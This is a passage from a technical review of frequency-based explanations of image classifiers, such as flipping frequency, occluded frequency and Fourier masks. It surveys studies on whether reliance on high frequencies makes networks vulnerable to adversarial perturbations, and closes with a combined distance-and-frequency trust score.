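| 1 to 20 | 400 | Cat |
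| 1 to 12 | 144 | Cat |
| 1 to 11 | 121 | Dog |

The prediction stays "cat" at every step between these rows until band 12 is removed, so the flipping frequency is 12. The model needs only 14% of the coefficients to reach its original answer. For a second photograph whose label changed when band 28 was removed, the prediction would depend on much finer detail.

The search in this example takes 22 passes through the model, one for the original image and 21 for the filtered versions. The longest possible search takes 33. The method needs no gradients, so it also works on a model that returns only a label.

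An image can have a flipping frequency of 12 even when band 12 contributes little to the prediction. For example, removing bands 13 to 32 could reduce the gap between the cat and dog logits from 5 to 0.2, and removing band 12 could then reduce it to −0.1. Bands 13 to 32 would account for nearly all of the reduction, but the flipping frequency would still be 12. Recording the gap after each step would show this without extra computation.

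In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) recorded such margins for Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images. They applied low-pass and high-pass filters to the images in 400 multiple-choice questions. In the examples they plotted, the margin shrank smoothly, well before the answer changed.

They also recorded a threshold for each image, the smallest cutoff at which the answer changed. A low-pass filter with a smaller cutoff removes more of the image, so this threshold corresponds to the most severe filter that changed the answer, whereas flipping frequency corresponds to the mildest. Their low-pass thresholds therefore don't show how much fine detail each answer needed, but they do support the more general conclusion that removing either high or low frequencies can change the model's answers.

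### Occluded frequency and learned masks

Flipping frequency removes bands cumulatively. Zifan Wang, Yilin Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, proposed removing one frequency at a time and leaving all the others in place. Their occluded-frequency score is the resulting drop in the logit of a class *c*:

$$O_i(x)=f_c(x)-f_c(x_{\text{without }i})$$

A large positive score means that frequency *i* supports the class, and a negative score means that it counts against the class. The scores cover all frequencies, so they contain more information than a single cutoff.

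For one correctly classified CIFAR-10 photograph, middle and high frequencies had the highest scores, and the lowest frequencies had low scores. Removing the top-scoring frequencies changed the photograph so little that a person would struggle to notice. However, averages over each class showed that the lowest frequency was the most important overall, so this photograph was not typical. In adversarially trained networks, the scores at middle and high frequencies were close to zero.

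The score ignores changes in the logits of other classes. If removing a frequency lowers the cat logit from 8 to 5 and the dog logit from 6 to 2, the score is 3, even though cat's lead over dog has grown from 2 to 3. The score can also miss duplicated evidence. If two frequencies each provide enough evidence for "cat" on their own, removing either one leaves the logit unchanged, so both score zero, even though removing both would change the prediction.

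Learned Fourier masks deal with duplicated evidence by considering all frequencies together. Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks*, multiply each Fourier coefficient of an image by a weight and transform the result back into pixels. They keep the network fixed and adjust only the weights *M*, which they choose to minimise

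$$e^{\left[L(\bar{x},y)-L(x,y)\right]^2}+\lambda\|M\|_1$$

Here *x̄* is the masked image and *L* is the network's loss. The first term keeps the loss the same as on the original image, and the second pushes as many mask weights as possible towards zero. This leaves a small set of frequencies that is enough to reproduce the network's output. The method can learn one mask for a whole dataset or a separate mask for each image.

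They tested the method on greyscale images from five ImageNet classes. The masks for single images kept very few frequencies. The masked images looked like unrecognisable textures, but the network classified them as well as the originals. They then kept only the frequencies that each mask had discarded. People could still recognise these images, but the network's accuracy fell by about 45%. Masks for an adversarially trained network gave more weight to low frequencies.

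A mask shows that some set of frequencies is enough for the prediction, but not that the network normally relies on that set. The method searches for mask weights that produce a particular loss on one image with a known label, so the mask may add evidence for that label. The masks of Karantzas and colleagues do contain class information, since a linear classifier could predict an image's class from its mask alone.

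Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models*, also found that a few frequencies are often enough to classify an image correctly. They adjust an image by gradient descent to reduce the network's loss, then rank frequencies by how strongly the original and adjusted images correlate at each one. Vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, needed only 4% of the Fourier components to classify 80% of the ImageNet images correctly, though those components need not be high-frequency ones.

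None of these methods can locate the important detail within the image, because each wave pattern covers the whole image. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) instead uses wavelets, which are wave patterns confined to a small area. For a picture of an elephant, the method showed that the prediction depended on the fine texture, contours and coarse edges of the trunk and ears.

### Why frequency scores can mislead

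Filtered images differ from the photographs a model was trained on, and that difference alone can change a prediction. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested an ordinary network on low-pass CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy was only 27.45%. Yet a network trained on such images reached about 90% on complete photographs, so the low frequencies contained nearly all the information needed. The ordinary network failed either because it relied on the missing detail or because the blurred images were unlike its training images, and the filtering test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

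Liu and colleagues argue that removing frequencies is nevertheless more reliable than removing pixels, because setting a wave's strength to zero removes it completely, while a blacked-out pixel still has a colour. They are right about the mathematics, but an image with a wave removed can still be unlike anything in the training data.

An alternative to deleting frequencies is to replace them with those of another image. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, combined the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another and asked people and models which object they saw. Among answers that matched one of the two objects, people chose the low-frequency object 79.5% of the time, InternVL3.5-8B 60.4% and Gemma-4-12B 44.1%. These hybrids contain the full range of frequencies, but they are unusual images. The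 test also measures which cue a model follows when the two conflict, which may differ from what it needs when they agree.

Natural images also have much less energy, meaning the sum of the squared coefficients, at high frequencies than at low ones. In the two-pixel image with values 0.6 and 0.4, the high coefficient holds only about 4% of the total. Removing the top ten bands of a photograph usually changes it far less than removing the bottom ten would. High-frequency energy also differs between images, so removing the bands above the same flipping frequency can change two photographs by very different amounts. Each of these removals is a perturbation that flips the prediction, so its length is an upper bound on the boundary distance.

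Flipping frequency depends only on the first change of label, but the label can change back as more bands are removed. Suppose that, in the cat example, the model predicts "dog" with 11 or 10 bands, "cat" again with 9, 8 or 7, and "dog" with 6 or fewer. The flipping frequency is still 12, even though seven bands are enough to produce the original label. A binary search would save time, but it can give the wrong answer. Here it would test 16, 8, 4, 6 and 7 bands in turn and report 7 instead of 12.

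Such reversals are plausible because extra detail can make predictions worse. *Frequency and Scale Perspectives of Feature Extraction* (2023) reports that adding high frequencies to images of barn spiders lowered a network's accuracy because it labelled more of them as a species of harvestman. Haohan Wang and colleagues found that low-pass filtering improved a detector's recognition of some objects in 1,684 of the 5,000 images in an object-detection test set. In an example from Liu and colleagues, removing 15 Fourier components corrected a vision transformer's misclassification.

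At the end of the search, the result depends on which class the model assigns to a blank image. If that class is "frog", some frog photographs may keep their label through every step and get the lowest possible flipping frequency, whatever features the model used to recognise them.

The line between low and high frequencies is a convention. In the cat example's square bands, the coefficient in row 20, column 20 belongs to band 20. A circular cutoff would group it with coefficients near row 28, column 3, because both positions are about 28 steps from the corner. Gavrikov and colleagues split their hybrid images at 15% of the highest frequency along each axis, whereas Haohan Wang and colleagues used circles of four different radii.

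Image size also affects measured reliance on high frequencies. A pattern needs at least two pixels per cycle, so a CIFAR-10 photograph can contain at most 16 cycles across its width, compared with 112 for an ImageNet photograph 224 pixels wide. The finest detail in CIFAR-10 would therefore count as fairly low-frequency in ImageNet, which may explain part of the contrast that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found between the two datasets. Enlarging an object within an image also moves its features to lower frequencies, so the same object can get a different score when the camera is closer.

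Finally, sharp edges and fine textures both produce high frequencies, so a frequency band doesn't correspond to one kind of visual feature. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Shunxin Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025) found that convolutional networks and transformers both rely on particular frequency patterns to classify ImageNet images, and that most of these patterns correspond to texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, though newer architectures and training methods reduce this reliance. A high flipping frequency is compatible with reliance on either texture or local shape.

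### Added noise and existing detail

A model can be sensitive to high-frequency noise without depending on the high-frequency detail already in the image, and vice versa. Two linear classifiers, each applied to its own two-coefficient image, show the difference. Each classifier gives its original label when its score is positive.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | low + 5 × high − 6 | low + 0.5 × high − 4 |
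| Image (low, high) | (10, 0.2) | (3, 4) |
| Score on the image | 5 | 1 |
| Score without the high frequency | 4 | −1 |
| Boundary distance, low frequency only | 5 | 1 |
| Boundary distance, high frequency only | 1 | 2 |

Classifier A keeps its label when a filter removes the high frequency, because the image contains so little of it. But a small high-frequency perturbation changes the label, because the weight is large (5). Classifier B changes its label under the filter, even though it is more sensitive to low-frequency perturbations. This happens because a linear classifier's sensitivity depends only on the weight, while its dependence on existing detail is the weight multiplied by the amount of that detail in the image.

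Heat maps and band distances measure a model's sensitivity to changes added to an input, while flipping frequency, occluded frequency and learned masks measure its dependence on frequencies the input already contains. The two are easy to confuse because some researchers infer one from the other.

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) used critical band masking, a method from vision science. They added noise to greyscale, low-contrast photographs in one frequency band at a time and measured how much noise reduced accuracy to 50%. If a little noise in a band is enough to do this, they conclude that recognition uses that band. They tested 14 people and 76 networks on the same 16 categories. People were sensitive to noise in a band about one octave wide, so its highest frequency is about twice its lowest. The networks'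 band was two to four times as wide, and adversarial training made it wider.

Classifier A is highly sensitive to noise at a frequency it barely relies on, so sensitivity to noise at a frequency does not establish reliance on it. The experiment shows that noise outside the human range disrupts networks, but a filtering test is needed to show whether the networks rely on the original detail at those frequencies.

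Wani and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-2B both by adding noise and by filtering out frequencies. Low-frequency, high-frequency and full-range noise each changed about half of the answers, so sensitivity was not limited to one band. This rate is surprisingly high for noise with a scale of at most 16/255, since rotating the images changed only 12% of the same model's answers in their main experiment. Removing either the low or the high frequencies could also change answers, but they report the noise and filtering results as separate distributions. For scoring single inputs, it would be useful to know whether the images whose answers change under high-frequency noise are also the ones whose answers change when high-frequency detail is removed.

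## Whether reliance on high frequencies causes vulnerability

A common argument holds that the more a network relies on fine detail, the easier it should be to fool with evasion attacks. Ordinary networks use fine detail that people ignore, and attackers change that detail because people are unlikely to notice. If the argument holds, a high flipping frequency indicates that an image is easy to attack, and training a network to ignore high frequencies should protect it.

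There is good evidence that networks use fine detail, including filtering experiments by Yin and colleagues and by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) also connects this to robustness. It compares two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 test images, keeping only the lowest 16 by 16 block of frequencies in each image. The ordinary network's accuracy fell from 94.43% to 46.71%, while an adversarially trained network's fell only from 81.98% to 78.63%. The more robust network needed much less fine detail. But adversarial training changes many things about a network, so we can't tell from this comparison which change made it robust.

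### Predictive but brittle features

The best-known explanation of why networks use such detail comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

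$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\right]\ge\rho>0$$

It is robustly useful if some correlation remains after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation *δ* within the budget for every image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\inf_{\delta}\,y\cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right]\ge\gamma>0$$

A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is predictive but brittle. Suppose that, before scaling, a faint stripe pattern has a strength of about +0.01 in cat photographs and −0.01 in dog photographs. The pattern predicts the class almost perfectly, but a perturbation of 0.02 along it reverses its sign. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any predictive feature, even a brittle one.

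To show that real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For each photograph, they chose a target class and altered the image slightly so that an ordinary network predicted that class. They then labelled the perturbed photograph with the target class, so a person might see a dog labelled "cat". They trained new classifiers on these images and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

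| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, with a random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, with a fixed target for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strictest test because, if every dog is labeled "cat", a classifier that learns from visible shapes will call dogs cats and fail on the real test set. The classifiers must have learned a good deal from the perturbations, so the perturbations contained information that is valid for ordinary photographs.

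Frequency is not part of these definitions. Yin and colleagues thought brittle features were probably related to the barely visible high-frequency detail in their filtered ImageNet images. But a weak coarse pattern, such as a slight tint across the whole photograph, can also be brittle. Ilyas and colleagues also left open the possibility that some adversarial examples have causes other than brittle features.

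### Which frequencies attacks change

The claim that attackers change mainly high frequencies was popular in the 2010s, and several groups proposed JPEG compression as a defence because it discards fine detail. In 2019, Yin and colleagues tested the claim by running PGD on whole test sets and averaging the frequency content of the successful perturbations. For an ordinary network, the perturbations were spread evenly over all frequencies, so they were high-frequency only by comparison with natural images, which are mostly low-frequency. For an adversarially trained network, the perturbations were mostly low-frequency. Yin and colleagues concluded that removing high frequencies does not make a network robust, because an attacker can change the low ones instead.

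The linear case shows why perturbations differ between models. The shortest L2 perturbation runs parallel to the weights, so its frequency content matches the classifier's sensitivity. In the earlier example, with weights of 3 for the low frequency and 4 for the high one, the high frequency accounts for 16/25, or 64%, of the perturbation's squared length. If the weights are instead 5 and 0, the classifier ignores the high frequency and the shortest perturbation is entirely low-frequency. But the weights still have a length of 5, so an input with a score of 8 is still 1.6 from the boundary. Reducing sensitivity to high frequencies therefore helps only if sensitivity to low ones does not increase enough to offset it.

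Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks. They trained one network only on low-pass images, then used 2,000 test images to compare the PGD perturbations for that network with those for ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The perturbations for the low-pass network were concentrated in the frequencies present in its training images. An attacker with access to the gradients doesn't need to know which frequencies a network uses, because following the gradients leads to perturbations in those frequencies.

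Attackers can also restrict themselves to low frequencies. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, attacked ImageNet models with perturbations that used only the lowest 128 by 128 of 299 by 299 DCT coefficients, about 18% of the total. They also ran the same attack with equally many coefficients taken from the middle of the range, from the top, or at random. Low frequencies always worked best, so their advantage did not come simply from having fewer coefficients to search.

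Sharma and colleagues attacked models including an adversarially trained network and the four best defences from a 2017 competition, each of which placed a filter or other preprocessing step in front of such a network. Low-frequency attacks worked better than unrestricted ones when the attacker could take only one step, or had computed the perturbation without accounting for the preprocessing. The winning defence, a trained denoiser, gave no extra protection against low-frequency attacks. Against an undefended network, however, unrestricted attacks worked better. The researchers concluded that the defended models were about as vulnerable to low-frequency attacks as undefended ones, and that the defences had mainly reduced vulnerability at other frequencies.

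The attacks had a perturbation limit of 16/255, four times the limit that RobustBench now uses for ImageNet. At that size the low-frequency perturbations were visible, although people still recognised the same things in the pictures. The results therefore show that low frequencies can be attacked, but not that such attacks can always go unnoticed.

### Differences between datasets

Sharma and colleagues got the opposite result on CIFAR-10. With a budget of 8/255, the unrestricted attack succeeded 54.6% of the time against an adversarially trained network. The rate fell to 46.4% when the attack was restricted to the lowest 16 by 16 frequency coefficients, and to 26.5% with the lowest 4 by 4. The last figure probably includes the 12.9% of images that the network misclassified without an attack. Sharma and colleagues attributed the difference to the small size of CIFAR-10 images, which limits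 the range of frequencies they can contain.

In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) compared three datasets directly, the third being TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. They used the DCT to find which frequencies in a perturbation most affected a network's output. In a separate experiment, they randomly removed 90% of the coefficients in the lowest quarter of the images' frequency range, trained networks on these images, and measured the loss of accuracy.

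| Dataset | Most effective frequencies, ordinary network | Most effective frequencies, adversarially trained network | Accuracy lost without most low frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | High | Lower | About 2% |
| TinyImageNet | Low to middle | Low to middle, more concentrated | About 10% |
| ImageNet | Low to middle | Low to middle, more concentrated | About 35% |

On the two larger datasets, ordinary networks were already most sensitive to low and middle frequencies, and they were still easy to fool. The idea that adversarial training shifts a network's sensitivity from high to low frequencies therefore comes largely from CIFAR-10.

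Image size does not seem to explain the whole difference. Maiya and colleagues shrank the ImageNet and TinyImageNet photographs, trained new networks on them, and found similar patterns. These also held for a different convolutional architecture and for L2 attacks. The L2 check is useful because the usual L-infinity attack takes the sign of each gradient value, which adds some high frequencies to a perturbation meant to contain only low ones.

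They also varied the frequencies used in adversarial training. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, putting more weight on low-frequency perturbations generally made the networks more robust but less accurate on clean images, although robustness on ImageNet dropped steeply when the weight reached 0.9. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then fell steeply as the weight increased, since the network also needed training against high-frequency attacks. Training helped most when it targeted the frequencies that attackers could exploit on a given dataset, which on ImageNet were mostly not the highest ones.

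### Convolutional networks and transformers

Architecture may also matter. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, applied low-pass filters of varying strength to clean and attacked images and measured the difference in accuracy between the two. They used four attacks to test several convolutional networks and three vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and some of these models on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

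When a filter left only the lowest frequencies in CIFAR-10 images, convolutional networks classified clean and attacked images about equally well. As the filter let through higher frequencies, accuracy on attacked images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. For transformers, accuracy on clean and attacked images already differed by 10 to 20 percentage points at low frequencies. Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks on convolutional networks work through middle and high frequencies, and attacks on transformers through low and middle ones.

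The filter makes this comparison hard to interpret, because it removes detail from the photograph as well as from the perturbation. Huang and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-18 classified only 2.98% of clean Tiny ImageNet photographs correctly when it received just the lowest 16 by 16 of their 64 by 64 frequencies. An attack can't lower that accuracy by more than 3 percentage points, however damaging its low frequencies are. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by filtering only the perturbation and adding it to an intact photograph. They found that low frequencies caused most of the damage to the ordinary ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, which contradicts the general conclusion about convolutional networks. The filter could also create some of the apparent difference between architectures if transformers handle blurred photographs better.

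Chen and colleagues did run a test without this problem, swapping frequencies between clean and attacked versions of the same image, but only for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They also suggest that filtering out middle and high frequencies can protect convolutional networks. The 40% peak doesn't establish this, because they computed the attacks against the network without the filter, and an attacker who knows about the filter can perturb the frequencies it lets through.

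### Training on low frequencies alone

If reliance on high frequencies causes vulnerability, removing it should make a network more robust. The low-pass network of Huang and colleagues is a direct test of this prediction. They trained it on images with only the lowest 16 by 16 frequencies, or 32 by 32 for Tiny ImageNet. It was barely more accurate on complete images than on low-pass ones, with 92.03% against 91.45% on CIFAR-10. The table shows each network's accuracy on complete images, first without an attack and then under a 20-step PGD attack.

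| Dataset | Ordinary training | Low-pass training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.43% / 0.0% | 92.03% / 0.05% | 81.98% / 51.69% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.95% / 0.0% | 67.94% / 0.0% | 54.18% / 27.81% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 60.48% / 0.0% | 55.76% / 0.0% | 46.64% / 23.33% |

The low-pass and adversarially trained networks both relied mainly on low frequencies, but only the adversarially trained one resisted the attack. Low reliance on high frequencies was therefore not enough to make a network robust. These figures don't rule out a small benefit from low-pass training, though. If it had doubled every boundary distance from 1/255 to 2/255, robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 would still be zero. Detecting such a change requires testing at smaller budgets.

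### Networks guided by brain recordings

*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, May 2026) used smaller budgets and started from networks that were already more robust than usual. These networks were trained with neural guidance, in which a network learns to classify images while also matching its last layer of features to brain activity from scans of people looking at photographs. Each guided network uses one of seven regions along the visual pathway. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that guidance by later regions, which respond to whole objects, improved robustness most. Random signals and mismatched brain responses worked less well.

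To find out whether frequency explains the gain in robustness, Shao and colleagues attacked the guided networks and several controls using PGD with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. They calculated the share of the successful perturbations' energy in each frequency band and called it the network's reliance on that band. Like a heat map, this share measures sensitivity to added changes, not dependence on existing detail. They then compared how much reliance on each band differed from that of an unguided network with the gain in robustness.

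| Band, in cycles per image | Rank correlation with robustness gain |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

Subramanian and colleagues had identified the band from 28 to 56 cycles as critical for human object recognition. More robust networks were more sensitive to this band and to the lowest frequencies, and less sensitive to the highest. On their own, these correlations would be impressive evidence that frequency determines robustness, though they come from only about ten networks.

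Shao and colleagues then tried to produce the same shifts without brain data. They trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on 50 ImageNet classes, replacing 30% or 50% of the training images with scrambled versions. The scrambling randomly shifted the wave patterns outside a chosen frequency band but kept their strength, so only the chosen band still contained a recognisable picture. They trained each network five times from different random starting weights. They tested robustness on 2,500 images using PGD at seven budgets from 1/255 to 7/255 and summarised it as the area under the accuracy curve.

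The scrambling moved sensitivity into the intended bands, but robustness did not change as the correlations predicted. Networks trained to favour the 28-to-56 band became less robust than the unmodified network, and more scrambling reduced their robustness further. Networks trained to favour both that band and the lowest frequencies also became less robust. Networks trained to favour low frequencies alone were about as robust as the unmodified network or slightly more so. The paper is inconsistent about this gain, since its methods section describes all the frequency-trained networks as comparable to the unmodified one or worse.

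The guided networks had started from pretrained weights, so Shao and colleagues trained two more low-frequency networks using the same recipe as the guided ones.

| Network | Size of its low-frequency shift | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to favour frequencies below 3.5 cycles | About twice that of the guided networks | No better than any guided network |
| Trained with a mixture of low-pass masks | Up to four times that of the guided networks | Equal to one of the better guided networks |

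The guided network that matched the second of these had hardly shifted towards low frequencies. Low-frequency training therefore gave some protection, but far less than a shift of that size would give if it were the main cause of robustness. Shao and colleagues conclude that the guided networks' frequency profile is mostly a by-product of learning more brain-like features.

This is the most informative experiment on the causal question so far, but it used only one small architecture and 50 classes, and it tested robustness only against PGD. Scrambled photographs are also unlike the test images, and training on them might reduce robustness in ways unrelated to frequency, which could hide part of a real benefit. In a further test, scrambling only the lowest frequencies reduced robustness more than scrambling only the 28-to-56 band, which again suggests that low frequencies make a modest contribution.

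### Flaws peculiar to one trained model

Some adversarial examples may not involve predictive features of any frequency. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks that change features of the data from attacks that exploit a flaw in one trained network, and calls the second kind adversarial bugs. If the stripe pattern in the earlier example helps to separate cats from dogs, other networks trained on the same data will probably use it too, but a flaw that arose by chance in one training run should not affect them.

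To tell the two apart, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and averaged their output probabilities. Call this average *f̃*. They compared its output on the original image *x* and the adversarial example *x′* using the Jensen–Shannon distance (JS), which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. They then divided by ρ, the average distance between clean images from the two classes involved:

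$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\left(\tilde f(x)\,\|\,\tilde f(x')\right)}{\rho}$$

A score of 1 means the other copies respond to the attack as if someone had replaced the image with one from the other class. A score near 0 means they hardly respond, so the attack depends on a flaw in the original network.

Two checks by Crawford and colleagues support the measure. In the first, ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time after small random changes such as cropping and rotation, while examples that the team had designed not to affect the other copies returned to their original label 85.7% of the time. The second check repeated the mislabelled-training-set experiment of Ilyas and colleagues with random target classes. Training on ordinary adversarial examples gave 62.0% accuracy on real CIFAR-10 photographs, close to the original result, but training on the specially designed examples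 gave 11.3%, about the same as guessing.

The next table shows how the mix changed with the L-infinity budget for ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. Each attack aimed at a specific wrong class, which is harder than causing any mistake at all, so robust accuracy is higher than under the usual attacks.

| Training | Budget | Robust accuracy | Successful attacks scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
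| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial | 5/255 | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial | 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

At the smallest budget, most successful attacks on the ordinary network exploited its own flaws, but at 8/255 almost none did. The larger attacks may still have passed through these flaws, because PGD keeps changing the input after it crosses the boundary and, with a large budget, can go on to change features that all the copies share. The cut-off of 0.1 is somewhat arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues expect a continuum between the two kinds of attack.

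Small budgets matter most for scoring single inputs, because boundary distance depends on the smallest successful perturbation. If that perturbation often exploits a flaw specific to one network, the distance will partly reflect chance events in training. Measuring which image features the prediction uses would not obviously detect such flaws.

Another experiment reduced the number of flaws without making the features more robust. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly. At 1/255, it raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of attacks scoring below 0.1 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average L2 perturbation needed to change data features stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network. Some vulnerability to small attacks therefore has little to do with brittle features.

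Removing brittle features from the training images doesn't reliably remove them from the network either. Ilyas and colleagues built a "robust" training set by altering images to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, ordinary training on the altered images gave 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255, far more than the usual 3.7%. At 8/255, however, it gave only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training, so the network was still fragile, as it was after low-pass training. Over 90% of the successful attacks at 8/255 scored above 0.1, so the network had apparently learned brittle features again.

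### From models to single inputs

The evidence links high-frequency sensitivity to vulnerability, mainly for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, ordinary networks are vulnerable even though they are most sensitive to low and middle frequencies, and the same may be true of transformers. Reliance on high frequencies seems to have at most a small causal effect. Shao and colleagues found that training networks to favour low frequencies modestly improved robustness at small perturbation budgets, while Huang and colleagues found that low-pass training gave almost no improvement at 8/255.

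All of these results compare networks or average over many images, so they can't show which images are most vulnerable within one network. For a single network, images that rely more on high frequencies could even be less vulnerable. One example is a linear classifier with the score low + high − 4, which keeps its label while the score is positive.

| Image (low, high) | Score | Score without the high frequency | Boundary distance |
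|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |
| (3, 3) | 2 | −1 | 1.41 |
| (3, 6) | 5 | −1 | 3.54 |

The first two images are equally far from the boundary, but only the second depends on its high frequency. The third also depends on its own high frequency, and is the most robust because its fine detail is strong evidence for the label. In a neural network, sensitivity also varies from image to image, so high-frequency reliance could occur with either a short or a long boundary distance. Finding out which is more common requires measuring reliance and distance on the same images.

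## Combining distance and frequency in one score

In 2022, Nayak and colleagues measured boundary distance and high-frequency reliance on the same CIFAR-10 images. They argued that distance alone can overstate robustness, because an image far from the boundary may still be easy to attack if its prediction depends on high frequencies. They proposed a score that is high only when an image lies far from the boundary and its prediction depends mainly on low frequencies.

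### Distance against attack steps

Nayak and colleagues begin their case against using distance alone with two scatter plots for an ordinary ResNet-18, one made with PGD and one with DeepFool. Each shows images' estimated boundary distance, which is the L2 length of the perturbation the attack found, against the number of steps the attack needed to change the prediction. In both plots, images at about the same distance needed different numbers of steps. Nayak and colleagues call the correlation between distance and steps low but don't report its value.

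They measure vulnerability by step count, so an input that takes fewer steps to attack counts as more vulnerable. On that assumption, distance can't fully capture vulnerability. They attribute the mismatch between distance and step count to the route the attack takes. Two perturbations can have the same length even if one search went straight to the boundary and the other took more steps along a winding path.

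This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't make distance a poor measure of vulnerability. The paper's threat model limits only the size of the perturbation, not the number of steps an attacker takes to find it. If two images are both 0.4 from the boundary, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can fool the model on either one, and following a more winding path takes only a few more passes through the model. Step counts also have the weaknesses described earlier, and DeepFool's are especially coarse because it needs so few rounds.

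Some of the scatter may also come from errors in the distances, which are only upper bounds. These errors may be larger with PGD because it doesn't search for the shortest perturbation.

### Frequency and the most vulnerable class

For the frequency part of the argument, Nayak and colleagues compared the least vulnerable CIFAR-10 class in an adversarially trained ResNet-18 (class 1) with the most vulnerable (class 3). These are automobiles and cats if the classes are numbered from zero, as in the dataset's files.

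| Class | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD | Average band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least vulnerable) | 92.50% | 64.80% | 1.06 |
| 3 (most vulnerable) | 48.30% | 16.40% | 9.44 |

The low accuracy on class 3 explains only part of the gap. If every image classified correctly under attack was also classified correctly without it, PGD caused errors on about 30% of the class 1 images that were originally classified correctly and 66% of those in class 3.

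The last column shows which bands the model needs to reproduce its original prediction. The paper reports a range from band 32 down to about band 9 for class 3 and down to about band 1 for class 1. The researchers most likely started with the highest band and added lower ones until the original prediction returned. Predictions for class 3 returned without the coarsest bands, while those for class 1 needed almost the whole image. Nayak and colleagues conclude that the vulnerable class relies mainly on high frequencies.

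On this reading, the test runs in the opposite direction from flipping frequency, which removes bands starting with the highest frequencies. The two can disagree. For example, if the coarse bands and the fine bands are each enough to identify a cat, the prediction returns early in this test but the flipping frequency is low. As with flipping frequency, the result may also depend on which class the network assigns to a nearly blank image, and comparing two classes can't rule this out.

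### The normalised scores and their harmonic mean

Distance and flipping frequency have different units, and a high value means more robust for one and less robust for the other. Nayak and colleagues rescale both to run from 0 to 1 over the dataset and reverse the second:

$$\hat d(x)=\frac{d(x)-d_{\min}}{d_{\max}-d_{\min}},\qquad \hat F(x)=1-\frac{F(x)-F_{\min}}{F_{\max}-F_{\min}}$$

The image farthest from the boundary has a normalised distance of 1, and the image with the highest flipping frequency has a reversed frequency score of 0. The combined score, which they also call the trust score, is the harmonic mean of the two:

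$$T(x)=\frac{2\,\hat d(x)\,\hat F(x)}{\hat d(x)+\hat F(x)+10^{-5}}$$

The small constant only prevents division by zero. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller value, so a good result on one measure can't make up for a bad result on the other. For example, an image with values of 0.8 and 0.2 gets 2 × 0.16/1.0 = 0.32, while an image with 0.5 and 0.5 gets 0.50, even though both have an ordinary average of 0.5.

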